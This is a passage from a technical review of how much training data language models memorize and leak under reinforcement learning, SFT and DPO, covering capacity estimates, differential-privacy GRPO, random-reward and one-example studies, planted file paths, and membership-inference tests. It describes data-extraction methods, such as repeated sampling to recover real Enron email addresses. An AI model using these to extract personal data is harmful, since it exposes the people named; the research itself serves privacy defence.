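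Partial memory of a text takes fewer bits than the table suggests. Barbero and colleagues found questions whose likelihood rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, a gain of 20 bits. If all 129,000 questions in that training set had gained as much, the total would be 2.6 million bits. Partial knowledge of the membership list takes even fewer. A test that classifies 60% of the candidates correctly needs about 0.03 bits per candidate, or 580 bits for all 20,000.

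The adapters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* are the exception, because their 208 bits are too few for any of this. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether each of 15,000 problems went into training. Someone using the adapter to guess which problems were included could get at most 57% of them right on average, and only if all 208 bits recorded membership and none were used for maths.

Capacity limits how much a model can memorize from pretraining. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues predict that membership tests can't work reliably on the average piece of pretraining text, because most modern models train on far more data than they can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits, while 15 trillion tokens at one bit each would need 15 trillion. The 1.5 million bits in 10,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of that capacity. Pretraining may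 have used most of the model's capacity, but lack of space is still a poor reason to expect the model to forget its reinforcement learning prompts.

### What an adapter stores in practice

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of its capacity an adapter uses when it learns a task. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using SFT or GRPO, for three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Then they counted how many more bits each adapter saved in encoding the answers to its training problems than the answers to unseen problems. They used control adapters trained on other additions to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

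SFT and GRPO both reached about 94% accuracy. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples (0.1 bits per example) and GRPO about 57 (0.03 bits per example), in an adapter that could hold millions of bits. The comparison isn't quite even, because GRPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. The bit counts also cover only the answers given their questions, so they would not reveal an imprint of the questions themselves.

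GRPO stored something here because the model already produced the right answer in most samples, and a rewarded sample contains the whole answer. Tan and colleagues tested the opposite case by mixing questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" into ordinary questions about personnel records. The answers to these added questions appeared only in the training targets. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of it in eight-digit identifiers, while GRPO stored none of either.

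The model never guessed an eight-digit identifier correctly, so its rewards carried no useful information about them. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which between 0 and 10 were right. A learner that drew every possible conclusion from its rewards would know a code after one correct guess. After ten, GRPO had shortened the code's encoding by only half a bit. GRPO learned much less about these codes than the rewards allowed, so the limit on reward information is not what held it back.

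### Training under a privacy guarantee

If the gains from reinforcement learning required details of individual prompts, a method that suppresses those details should lose the gains. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung tried this in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*. Take two prompt sets that differ by one prompt, and any collection of possible trained weights. Let $p$ be the probability that training on one prompt set ends somewhere in that collection, and $p'$ the probability for the other prompt set. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

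$$p \le e^{\epsilon}\,p' + \delta$$

holds in every such case. A small $\epsilon$ means that adding or removing a prompt hardly changes the odds of any outcome.

Their version of GRPO samples about 128 of some 7,000 prompts per round and combines the gradients from each prompt's eight rollouts into one vector. It shortens any vector longer than a fixed limit, then adds up the vectors and mixes in random noise. On the maths tasks, the noise was eight to nine times as long as the largest signal the shortened gradients could produce.

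They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with $\epsilon = 8$. As a control, they ran the same procedure with every advantage set to zero, which removes only the reward. The control stayed within 0.4 points of the untrained model. Private GRPO beat the control by 2.65 points on MATH and 3.24 on GSM8K, and was ahead with every random seed. Its gain over the untrained model was 85% of ordinary GRPO's gain on MATH and 90% on GSM8K, although the ordinary runs used one seed each and different settings.

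These results suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on any particular prompt. But the guarantee at $\epsilon = 8$ is weak. If a membership test wrongly flags a share $f$ of the unused prompts, the guarantee caps the share of training prompts the test can correctly identify at $e^\epsilon f + \delta$. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the guarantee allows a nearly perfect test even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

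The runs with $\epsilon = 1$ are better evidence. At that setting, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate can identify at most 0.27% of the training prompts. When Zhao and colleagues trained on MATH with two seeds, accuracy was 0.57 points lower than at $\epsilon = 8$ (95% interval from 1.19 lower to 0.06 higher). So the model probably kept most of its gain even though its weights carried very little information about whether any one prompt was in the training set.

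The model learned something fairly general on MATH. When Zhao and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, its lead over the control shrank from 2.65 points to 1.34. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 668 problems, out of 4,499, on which the original model had not put its answer in the required box. Thousands of prompts can teach a model to box its final answer, so no single prompt is essential. Formatting can't explain the GSM8K result in the same way, because the GSM8K scorer accepts any final number.

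Under the same guarantee, private GRPO scored 2.3 to 3.8 points higher than private SFT on the two maths tasks, whether SFT imitated the reference solutions or the model's own correct answers. The second kind of SFT also trains on the model's own text, so the source of the text can't explain the whole lead. Zhao and colleagues point out that imitating correct answers only reinforces answers to problems the model can already solve, while GRPO also learns from the contrast between right and wrong attempts.

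The lead disappeared on CommonsenseQA, the short-answer test, where SFT on the correct answers scored 71.7% and GRPO 71.5%. The targets are four tokens long and state only the right option, a choice among five that takes 2.3 bits, so imitation has almost no irrelevant wording to learn.

Private GRPO kept only 45% of the gain from ordinary GRPO on CommonsenseQA, where the model had more to learn. The rest of the gain may have required details of particular prompts, but 100 noisy rounds may also have been too few, because the noise reduces the progress each step makes towards the general skill.

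The guarantee covers a modified algorithm that is prevented from relying on individual prompts, so it does not show that ordinary GRPO avoids imprinting its training prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the private and ordinary models with a membership attack.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Random rewards do not depend on the answer key. If a coin toss decides each reward, the tosses are part of $U$, so the weights are a function of $X$ and $U$ alone and $I(W;K\mid X,U)$ is zero, even though the prompts still enter every update. Mao and colleagues prove a matching result, that such a reward carries no information about whether a response is correct.

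Models can improve even when rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points by training it with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

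The result is odd because the coin flip raises each rollout's probability as often as it lowers it, so a plain GRPO update averages to zero. Shao and colleagues suspect the result comes from GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. They think the rule favours habits the model already has, such as Qwen's reasoning in code.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination. Both they and Yan and colleagues propose that random rewards help the model retrieve answers it saw in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only part of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, even better than the general Qwen model. To test their explanation, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards brought steady gains on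 these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

Chen and colleagues reply in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that their datasets are not among the training sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This reply is weak because a list of sources can't rule out copies on scraped web pages, whereas Wu and colleagues' completion test checks for the text itself. Chen and colleagues' finding that random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family is harder to dismiss.

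Mao and colleagues add evidence from synthetic arithmetic problems, where contamination is an unlikely explanation, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 4.3 points at the end of general pretraining, but by 26.8 points, from a start of 13.5%, shortly after the model moved to a more selective data mix. Most of that larger gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 and exceeding 10 points at only three checkpoints.

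The starting model seems to matter more than the text it trains on. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from before the change of data and one from after it, on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. On rollouts generated by the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint reached at most 9.5%, while the later one reached 80.0% in its best run.

In their most telling test of the role of prompts, they replaced the maths problem with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve it and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was also replaced with random tokens, no run got above 23%. So the model needed a cue about the kind of task, and in the best runs that cue was enough, even with no actual problem in the prompt.

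### A single training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the correct rewards but cut the prompt set to one math problem, which asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 74.0% on MATH500, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to other subjects and reports that training on one specially designed problem beat training on larger datasets.

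The answer key for the sail problem is 12.8, although 12.7 is closer to the true value. The untrained model answered 12.8 in 6.3% of its samples, so the key supplied about 4 bits of information. Even those bits were mostly unnecessary, because the model still reached 63.4% with no reward at all, only a term in the loss that encourages varied output. Training with a key of 929,725, which the model never guessed, gave 64.4%, while a key of 4, which it could guess and learn, gave only 57.0%.

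Much of the improvement therefore has little to do with this problem or its answer. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it, and part of the gain from training on the full set, to fixing the model's answer format. The contamination objection also applies, because Wu and colleagues tested the same model and benchmark families. The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with 1,209. These results still support the narrower point that most of what these models learned from the full set did not depend on the details of its other 1,208 problems.

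The same experiment also shows that a model can store more than its task requires. The Qwen model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but training continued. By step 1,860, after nearly two million rollouts, its answer to that problem had turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. On MATH500 it still wrote readable solutions and scored 74%. The model had learned a behaviour specific to the training prompt that wasn't needed for the test score and couldn't be detected from it. Ordinary runs repeat each prompt far less often, but Liu and colleagues could still detect a trace of the training prompts after such runs.

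## How much training text comes back word for word

A model's weights can have room for a training text that the model never writes out. The most direct count of how often models reproduce training text is still from Pappu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google, published in June 2024. Their early study mostly used small models. The language model was Gemini Nano-1, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the reward model had 220 million. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison since. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Pappu co-wrote, describes research on how memorized text passes through reinforcement learning as limited and discusses only this study.

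### A dataset of invented code

Pappu and colleagues needed text that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They had Gemini Ultra, a much larger model than the one they were training, write 6,554 short Python programs that use `legitimate_crypto`, a cryptography library that doesn't exist. The model in training completes code, so its input is the text before and after a gap, and its target is the missing text.

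In about 3,500 of the programs, the target is a randomly chosen line, and the reward model learned to treat all of these lines as good completions. The other 2,992 programs open a file, and the target is the file path. In 1,489 of them, Pappu and colleagues replaced the path with one containing an invented person's name, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, and labelled it good. They kept the original paths in the remaining 1,503 and labelled them bad. They planted only 100 different paths, so each appears in about 15 programs.

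Pappu and colleagues counted the training text that came back using their counterfactual test, with its cut-off of 0.1. The test skips targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that closely resemble something in the surrounding code. It also slides the target along the model's output and keeps the best match, because models trained with RLHF tend to keep writing past the gap. For example, one model produced the target line exactly and then several more lines, so the target's distance was 0.82 from the whole output but 0 from the best match.

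The rates below may be somewhat too high because the control model was trained on none of the programs, and so had no exposure to the invented library they use. A model trained on only some of the programs could learn the library's function names and stock comments, then correctly predict some lines in the rest. The test would count those lines as memorized.

### What came back at each stage

| How the targets reached the model | Code lines memorized | Planted file paths reproduced |
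|---|---|---|
| SFT on the targets | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

In the reinforcement learning run, the model saw the code around each gap in its prompt but could learn the target only through the reward model. The zero for file paths is expected, because a model that has never seen the name of Megan Collins's folder will almost never write it and so will almost never be rewarded for it. GRPO failed to learn the eight-digit identifiers in Tan and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

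The KL penalty might also have limited memorization. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal model, if one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. This factor is about 7 at a weight of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. At 0.005 it is $e^{200}$, so the penalty barely limits the change.

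When Pappu and colleagues lowered the penalty weight to 0.005, the model ended up writing only `#`. Comments make up 40–50% of the lines in the programs with code-line targets, and all of those targets were labelled good, so the reward model had probably learned to score any comment highly. They tried again with a reward model trained only on the file-path programs and still found no memorized paths. A weak penalty lets the model move towards a planted path, but only after the model has generated that path by chance.

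It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 17.6% and 0.9% comes from the method, because the training settings also differed. SFT ran for 18 passes at learning rates of 0.005 to 0.01, and reinforcement learning for about 11 passes at 0.000003. Learning rates don't compare directly across methods, but this SFT recipe clearly hurt the model's performance. The model solved 6.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark, while the control model, which had gentler fine-tuning on other code, solved 18.3%. Another model with the same SFT settings memorized only 319 code lines, or 9%. SFT will probably still memorize more than reinforcement learning in other set-ups, but the factor of 20 may not hold.

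The results were similar with larger models. Gemini Pro, trained with Gemini Nano-1 as its reward model, reproduced very little of the reward model's data, whether that was the invented code, a public code dataset or conversations in ordinary English.

### The prompts themselves

Pappu and colleagues ran a separate test on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* points out that these are the records that most need protecting in RLVR, which has no human preference data to leak. Pappu and colleagues trained a model using the invented programs only as prompts, with a reward model that had not been trained on them. They then took prompts of at least 100 tokens, gave the model 50 tokens and compared its output with the next 50.

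After 70 passes with the KL weight at 0.005, the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, and stronger KL penalties lowered that percentage. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the memorization rate after 14 passes. Gemini Pro memorized slightly more than Gemini Nano-1 but stayed below 1% on all three datasets.

This 0.5% isn't directly comparable with the 17.6% for SFT because the two figures come from different tests. In the first, the model has to reproduce 50 tokens of a prompt, which no term in the loss trains it to write. In the second, it has to reproduce a target that SFT trains directly, and it is given the code on both sides of the gap. A matching comparison would test how often an SFT model reproduces its prompts when the prompt tokens were left out of the training loss. Pappu and colleagues didn't run one, so their study gives a low absolute rate for reinforcement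 learning prompts but doesn't show that imitation imprints prompts more strongly.

### IPO on the same programs

IPO uses the same margin $m$ as DPO, but its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO keeps widening the margin, with less and less force. IPO has a fixed target for the margin, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and pulls the margin back if it overshoots. On code lines, IPO left about as strong an imprint as SFT, although its fixed target might suggest a lighter one. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that direct preference training belongs with imitation.

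The comparison between IPO and RLHF has several weaknesses. IPO ran on Gemma models and RLHF on Gemini models, which differ in pretraining as well as size. The control for IPO was pretrained Gemma without the fine-tuning on code that the other control had, so it would have guessed fewer lines by skill alone. The study doesn't report how long IPO trained or at what learning rate. It also doesn't explain where the preference pairs came from. IPO needs a rejected response for every chosen one, but this dataset has only one completion per program, labelled good or bad.

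SFT reproduced half of the file paths and IPO almost none. This may be because the task had an easy general solution. If the rejected response was an ordinary path, the model could reduce the loss by preferring any path with a person's name in it, much as the larger models in Feng and colleagues' film review experiment could prefer any positive text. A randomly chosen line of code doesn't differ from its alternatives in such a simple way. Likelihood displacement is another possible reason, since two file paths in the same program have similar gradients.

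The 0.6% also doesn't mean that the names were safe, because the test counts a path as correct only if it belongs to that particular program. Each planted path belongs to about 15 of the 1,489 programs, so a model that wrote the same path everywhere would be right about 1% of the time. A score of 0.6%, or about nine programs, is therefore compatible with a model that writes somebody's name in every gap. The exact zero for RLHF is better evidence, since a model that wrote the same path everywhere would have scored about 15 hits.

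Later work shows that preference optimization can also remove text from a model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) used DPO to steer a model away from functions it had memorized and towards preferred alternatives. When the alternatives were rewritten versions of those functions, memorization fell meaningfully and the model stayed above 0.9 on the study's utility scale. Training that only penalized the memorized code did more damage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), DPO led to less leakage of names and addresses than the SFT baseline on a synthetic dataset. Preference optimization can therefore make memorized text easier or harder to extract, depending on whether that text is the preferred or the rejected response.

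### What stays in the reward model

RLHF keeps the preference data out of the language model's loss but uses it to train the reward model. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, reward models that had trained on the planted paths scored them clearly differently from ordinary paths, while one that hadn't gave both kinds nearly the same scores.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measured this for individual pairs in two datasets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. Its authors trained reward models on many different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of some and not of others, and computed

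$$\text{CM} = \Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair in training}) - \Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair held out})$$

where "correct" means that the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. This is a better control than Pappu and colleagues had, because the held-out models still see plenty of similar data. The vast majority of pairs were easier to classify after training on them, but most were easy anyway, and pairs with a high CM were rare. The measure concerns the judgment, so it gives no indication of whether anyone could recover the text. A company that keeps its reward model private keeps this trace private too.

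### Text memorized before reinforcement learning

A model has usually memorized some text from pretraining and imitation before reinforcement learning starts. Pappu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning changes how much of this text the model retains. They fine-tuned a model on the invented programs, then applied reinforcement learning with other prompts and a reward model that had not been trained on those programs.

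| KL weight | Of 319 memorized lines, share still memorized | Planted paths reproduced | Accuracy at filling in single lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100% | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.5 | 43–47% | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| 0.1 | 43–47% | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.005 | 43–47% | 12.6% | 21.7% |

The study gives one range for the surviving lines across all three runs. According to the abstract, memorized examples survive in the majority of cases, but the figure is slightly under half. With the weak penalty, leakage of the planted paths fell by more than three quarters. However, the model that leaked least also lost more than half of its ability to complete code, as measured by a standard benchmark (last column). The drop in leakage may therefore be part of a general decline in the model's abilities.

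The loss of code lines is odd in another way, because more than half of them disappeared even under the strongest penalty, which left the paths and the benchmark score intact. Selection probably explains part of this. The study counts only lines that passed the 0.1 threshold before reinforcement learning, so the count can only go down, and even a small change in the model would remove lines that had barely passed.

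Zhang and Mireshghallah found movement the other way. They used no KL penalty at all, which on Pappu and colleagues' evidence should have weakened old memories, yet training on harmless trivia more than doubled DeepSeek-V3.1's recall of Enron email addresses. Qwen3.5-397B, the middle-sized of their three models, went from 5.0% to 13.5%. They also asked the models simply to list any Enron addresses they knew, without giving a name:

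| Model | Real addresses listed before | Real addresses listed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50 | 83 |

The share of DeepSeek's listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, so the increase didn't come just from longer lists of guesses. DeepSeek also refused 8.78% of requests for a named person's address both before and after training, so fewer refusals don't explain it either. The two Qwen models refused about 5 percentage points less often, which could explain a little of their increase. Scores on a small general-knowledge test held steady, so a developer who checked only capability and refusals would have missed the change.

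The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's study, DeepSeek recalled 31 of the 200 target addresses before training and 74 after it, so training could have added up to 169 addresses but removed at most 31. Pappu and colleagues' count of code lines could only fall. Zhang and Mireshghallah also took the best result from repeated attempts, which pick up text that a model has memorized only weakly, whereas Pappu and colleagues took the single most likely completion.

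That doesn't explain why the rate for the planted paths stayed flat when it had room to rise. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of training rewarded different things. Rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts strengthens whatever it uses to retrieve facts, including email addresses. Rewarding it for pleasing code completions doesn't strengthen its recall of file paths in the same way. If so, the risk is greatest when the reward favours recall, and training on maths may raise it much less. Nobody has tested maths training with the same addresses.

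Amplification also happens outside reinforcement learning. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite a study in which fine-tuning on plot summaries brought back word-for-word recall of books by authors who weren't in the fine-tuning data. But reinforcement learning may preserve more of what a model has already learned. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found across several tasks and models that SFT reduces accuracy on tasks outside the training set more than GRPO does. If memorized text behaves like other skills, which the study didn't test, it should survive reinforcement learning better than it survives further imitation training.

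Models also retain sentences they write during reinforcement learning. Atmakuru and Goyal trained their models for a second pass through the data and found that recall of false statements reinforced in the first pass generally stayed about the same. A KL penalty hardly helped, lowering the average increase in recall from 5.66 points to 5.14 on one of their two datasets. Its weight was only 0.001, however, so a stronger penalty might do more, though it would presumably also limit what the model learns.

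### Low rates and successful extraction

Barbero and colleagues got a model to recite reinforcement learning prompts without giving it any part of them. This is consistent with a rate below 0.5%, because 0.5% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 questions is 645, easily enough to include the exact copies they found.

The tests also differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Invented programs | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Enron addresses |
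|---|---|---|---|
| Could the text be in the pretraining data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the model was given | 50 tokens of the prompt | A general introduction | A name, or a request for a list |
| Attempts | The most likely continuation | 100,000 random samples | Repeated samples |
| What counted as a match | Edit distance up to 0.1 | An exact copy | An exact address |
| Control | A model without the data | None | 100 invented addresses |

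Matching by meaning explains only part of the disagreement. In the SFT data, Barbero and colleagues found at least ten times as many matches by meaning as by string. The method also matters for code, since two functions can do the same thing with different text. The DPO experiment on memorized code used 65 functions that the model had memorized as text and 210 whose behavior it had memorized. But the polynomial exercise was an exact copy, so it would also have counted as a match under Pappu and colleagues' string test.

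The text a model is given to start from makes a bigger difference. With string matching, free samples from OLMo 2 contained a negligible amount of SFT data, while Pappu and colleagues' SFT model reproduced 17.6% of the missing lines when given the surrounding code. The models and data differ, but the results differ in the usual direction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt with the standard method of giving a model the start of a training text. For Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, the relative score for reproducing at least 50 tokens was 0.57 with no prompt and 0.44 with a minimal cue, but 0.07 with generic requests and 0.13 with specific ones. Ordinary users are therefore much less likely to encounter memorized text than testers who prompt the model with the start of it.

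Free sampling makes up for this by making many attempts. It can recover a text that appears only once in 100,000 samples, which a method that always takes the most likely continuation can miss. Xiong and colleagues report that random sampling nearly doubles the measured risk of leakage.

Training can also make a question far more likely without changing whether the model can reproduce it word for word. Suppose a 40-token question becomes a million times likelier because the probability of every token rises from 53% to 75%. Each token was already the most likely choice before training, so picking the most likely token each time would complete the question perfectly from its first few tokens, both before and after training. Pappu and colleagues' measure would show no effect, because the control model also passes.

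Likelihoods and recitation tests are poor guides to how much a model leaks in conversation. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* describes models fine-tuned on invented biographies and then trained to follow instructions. Models with better word-for-word memory of the biographies did not necessarily reveal more when asked about the people in chat.

The control matters most for deciding where a recited text came from. Pappu and colleagues used programs that couldn't have been in the pretraining data, and after 70 passes of reinforcement learning the model could recite fewer than 0.5% of them. Open-Reasoner-Zero probably made little more than one pass through its questions, and its Qwen base model had already memorized some public maths problems. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3. Open-Reasoner-Zero was larger than Gemini Nano-1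 and trained without a KL penalty, both of which favour memorization, but Gemini Pro's rate of under 1% suggests that size alone wouldn't explain the difference. The low rate that Pappu and colleagues found makes it more likely that Open-Reasoner-Zero had learned most of the questions it recited before reinforcement learning began.

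## Whether a prompt's use in reinforcement learning can be detected

A model that can't recite a training prompt may still answer it differently than it would have without the training. Membership tests are meant to detect that difference. They work well on SFT data, where they rely on something that RLVR lacks.

### Why the older tests fail on RLVR

Most membership tests for language models measure how easily the model predicts a given text. The simplest uses the model's average loss on the text, which is low when the model assigns high probability to most of the tokens. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because a text that the model never trained on usually contains a few that the model gives very low probability. A third test divides the loss by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data just because it is easy to predict. All three suit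 SFT, which makes a fixed text more likely on every pass.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how well such tests do. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for five passes on each of three datasets, then compared 1,000 to 2,000 training examples with as many examples from the test set. These are the AUCs from the loss alone:

| Dataset | Output layer trained | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
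|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sentences describing structured facts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Prefix tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors that the model processes along with its input. At the other extreme, training every weight on the Wikipedia text gave an AUC of 0.9999.

Some of this signal probably existed before fine-tuning. When Hou and colleagues subtracted the original model's loss, the 0.90 fell to 0.68, which suggests that the training sentences were already easier to predict than the test sentences. The same subtraction barely changed the Wikipedia result. However, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss test did no better than chance after LoRA training on the Wikipedia text. So training on a fixed target text doesn't always leave a detectable imprint,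 but enough trainable weights can make the imprint almost perfectly detectable.

In RLVR there is no stored response to score. A tester could score the question or a reference solution from the original dataset, but the question's tokens are never training targets, and the model didn't train on the reference solution. The tester could also sample new responses from the trained model, but a model assigns high probability to its own responses whether or not it trained on the prompt.

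Liu and colleagues tried the older tests anyway, on reference solutions and on the model's own responses, with and without correction for the original model. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no test detected more than 1.6% of the training prompts.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) supports this with a direct comparison. It describes training Qwen2-7B by SFT and by GRPO, then testing whether MATH-500 problems used in training could be told apart from those that weren't. The GRPO run mixed 64 of these problems into a set of 640 prompts and held out another 64. Training on a problem left a far stronger trace under SFT. GRPO changed the model's loss on the reference solutions, but the change didn't separate the problems it had used from the others.

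### Comparing the model before and after training

Liu and colleagues' test needs no target text. It samples eight responses to a prompt from the trained model and eight from the model before RLVR, then compares how the two behave, including how often they succeed. If the earlier model solved the polynomial exercise once in eight attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training may have included the exercise.

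The rest concerns probabilities. For the trained model's responses, the test computes

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\left(\rho_{i,t} - \log\rho_{i,t} - 1\right)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the earlier model gives a token, divided by the probability that the trained model gives it. A token contributes nothing if the two models agree, 0.19 if training doubled its probability and 0.31 if training halved it. Two more features measure how much likelier the responses became overall, one of them adjusted for repetitive text. A small classifier, trained on prompts whose membership is known, combines all of these into one score.

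The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO or DAPO on problems from the MATH dataset. The AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 for the two GRPO models and 0.84 and 0.82 for the two DAPO models. At the strict threshold, the test identified between 7% and 15% of the training prompts.

The strict figures are less precise than they look because the breakdown of results covers only about 508 prompts, used and unused together. A single false alarm would push the false-alarm rate above 0.1%, so the figures in effect count training prompts that scored higher than every unused prompt in the sample.

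Still, even a modest rate could be useful to someone who owns a collection of prompts. Suppose the test does catch 10% of training prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the owner has 1,000 prompts. The test should flag about 100 if a developer trained on all of them, and about one if the developer used none. On seeing about 100 flags, the owner could be confident that the developer had used the collection, but would still be unsure about most of the individual prompts.

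In Liu and colleagues' ablation, the success rates played a larger role at the strict threshold, although Liu and colleagues credit the probability features with much of the test's success there. With all the features, the test caught 15.4% of the training prompts in one setting. It caught 11.4% with only the success rates from before and after training, and none with only the trained model's success rate. Presumably the test identifies a training prompt by a jump from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, which rarely happens on a prompt that the model didn't train on.

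### Prompts the model was still learning

If that is right, the test should fail on prompts where no such jump is possible. Liu and colleagues checked this by sorting the prompts into groups and training a separate classifier for each. A prompt counted as mastered if both models solved it in every sample, and as never solved if neither model ever did. The model was still learning to solve the remaining prompts.

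| AUC | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Never solved | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Already mastered | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| All prompts | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

This is expected from the GRPO gradient, because a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward adds almost nothing to the update. The wording of the responses also changed less between the two models on mastered prompts than on the others, which fits this explanation.

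Part of the pattern follows from how the groups are defined. Both success rates are 100% for every mastered prompt, so the test's most useful features can't distinguish used prompts from unused ones. The probability features also failed on these prompts, which is the informative result.

The never-solved prompts are harder to explain, because the test did better than chance on them after GRPO even though their rewards are also all equal. The model may have solved some of them occasionally during training, when it sampled 16 responses per pass, even if none of the eight later samples was correct. Another possible explanation is GRPO's KL term, which still acts on these prompts. DAPO has no KL term, which would fit its lower figures, but GRPO's KL weight was only 0.001, so the effect may have been too small to matter.

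The 7B model had already mastered about 190 of the 508 prompts, compared with about 118 for the 3B model. A stronger starting model leaves fewer prompts that a test can detect, unless the developer also switches to harder ones. This limitation is less serious than it sounds for an owner worried about unauthorized use, because the prompts the model learned most from are also the easiest to trace.

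### The gap between training prompts and new ones

The signal grows as training continues. Early in the maths runs, the models did about as well on unused prompts as on training prompts, and the test performed close to chance. Its AUC rose as the gap in the models' performance widened.

Liu and colleagues also compared two sets of problems that differ in how well the training carries over to new ones. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, the accuracies were:

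| Problems | Training prompts, before and after | Unused prompts, before and after | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MATH problems | 47% → 89% | 44% → 57% | 33 points |
| Reworded synthetic versions | 48% → 75% | 49% → 62% | 13 points |

The test was almost perfect on the original problems and much weaker on the reworded ones. The model improved by 13 points on unused prompts in both cases, so the difference comes from how much more it improved on the prompts it was trained on.

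The near-perfect result calls for some caution because, in other runs on the original problems, the training prompts were easier from the start. The 3B model trained with DAPO began at 54% on training prompts and 38% on unused ones, so a test could have told many of them apart before any training. The reworded problems don't have this flaw, since the two groups started within about two percentage points of each other.

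Stronger regularization doesn't easily remove the signal. Raising the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the AUC for the 7B GRPO model only from 0.75 to 0.73. For the 3B model, the strict detection rate dropped from 7.3% to 0.6%, but the model also lost about half of its reward gain. Prompt-level differential privacy could cap the strict detection rate in advance, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* shows for a modified GRPO.

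### How realistic the test is

The main runs made 60 passes over a small set of training prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt in each pass, for a total of up to 960 rollouts per prompt. This is far more repetition than in Open-Reasoner-Zero's run, and it should make the prompts easier to detect.

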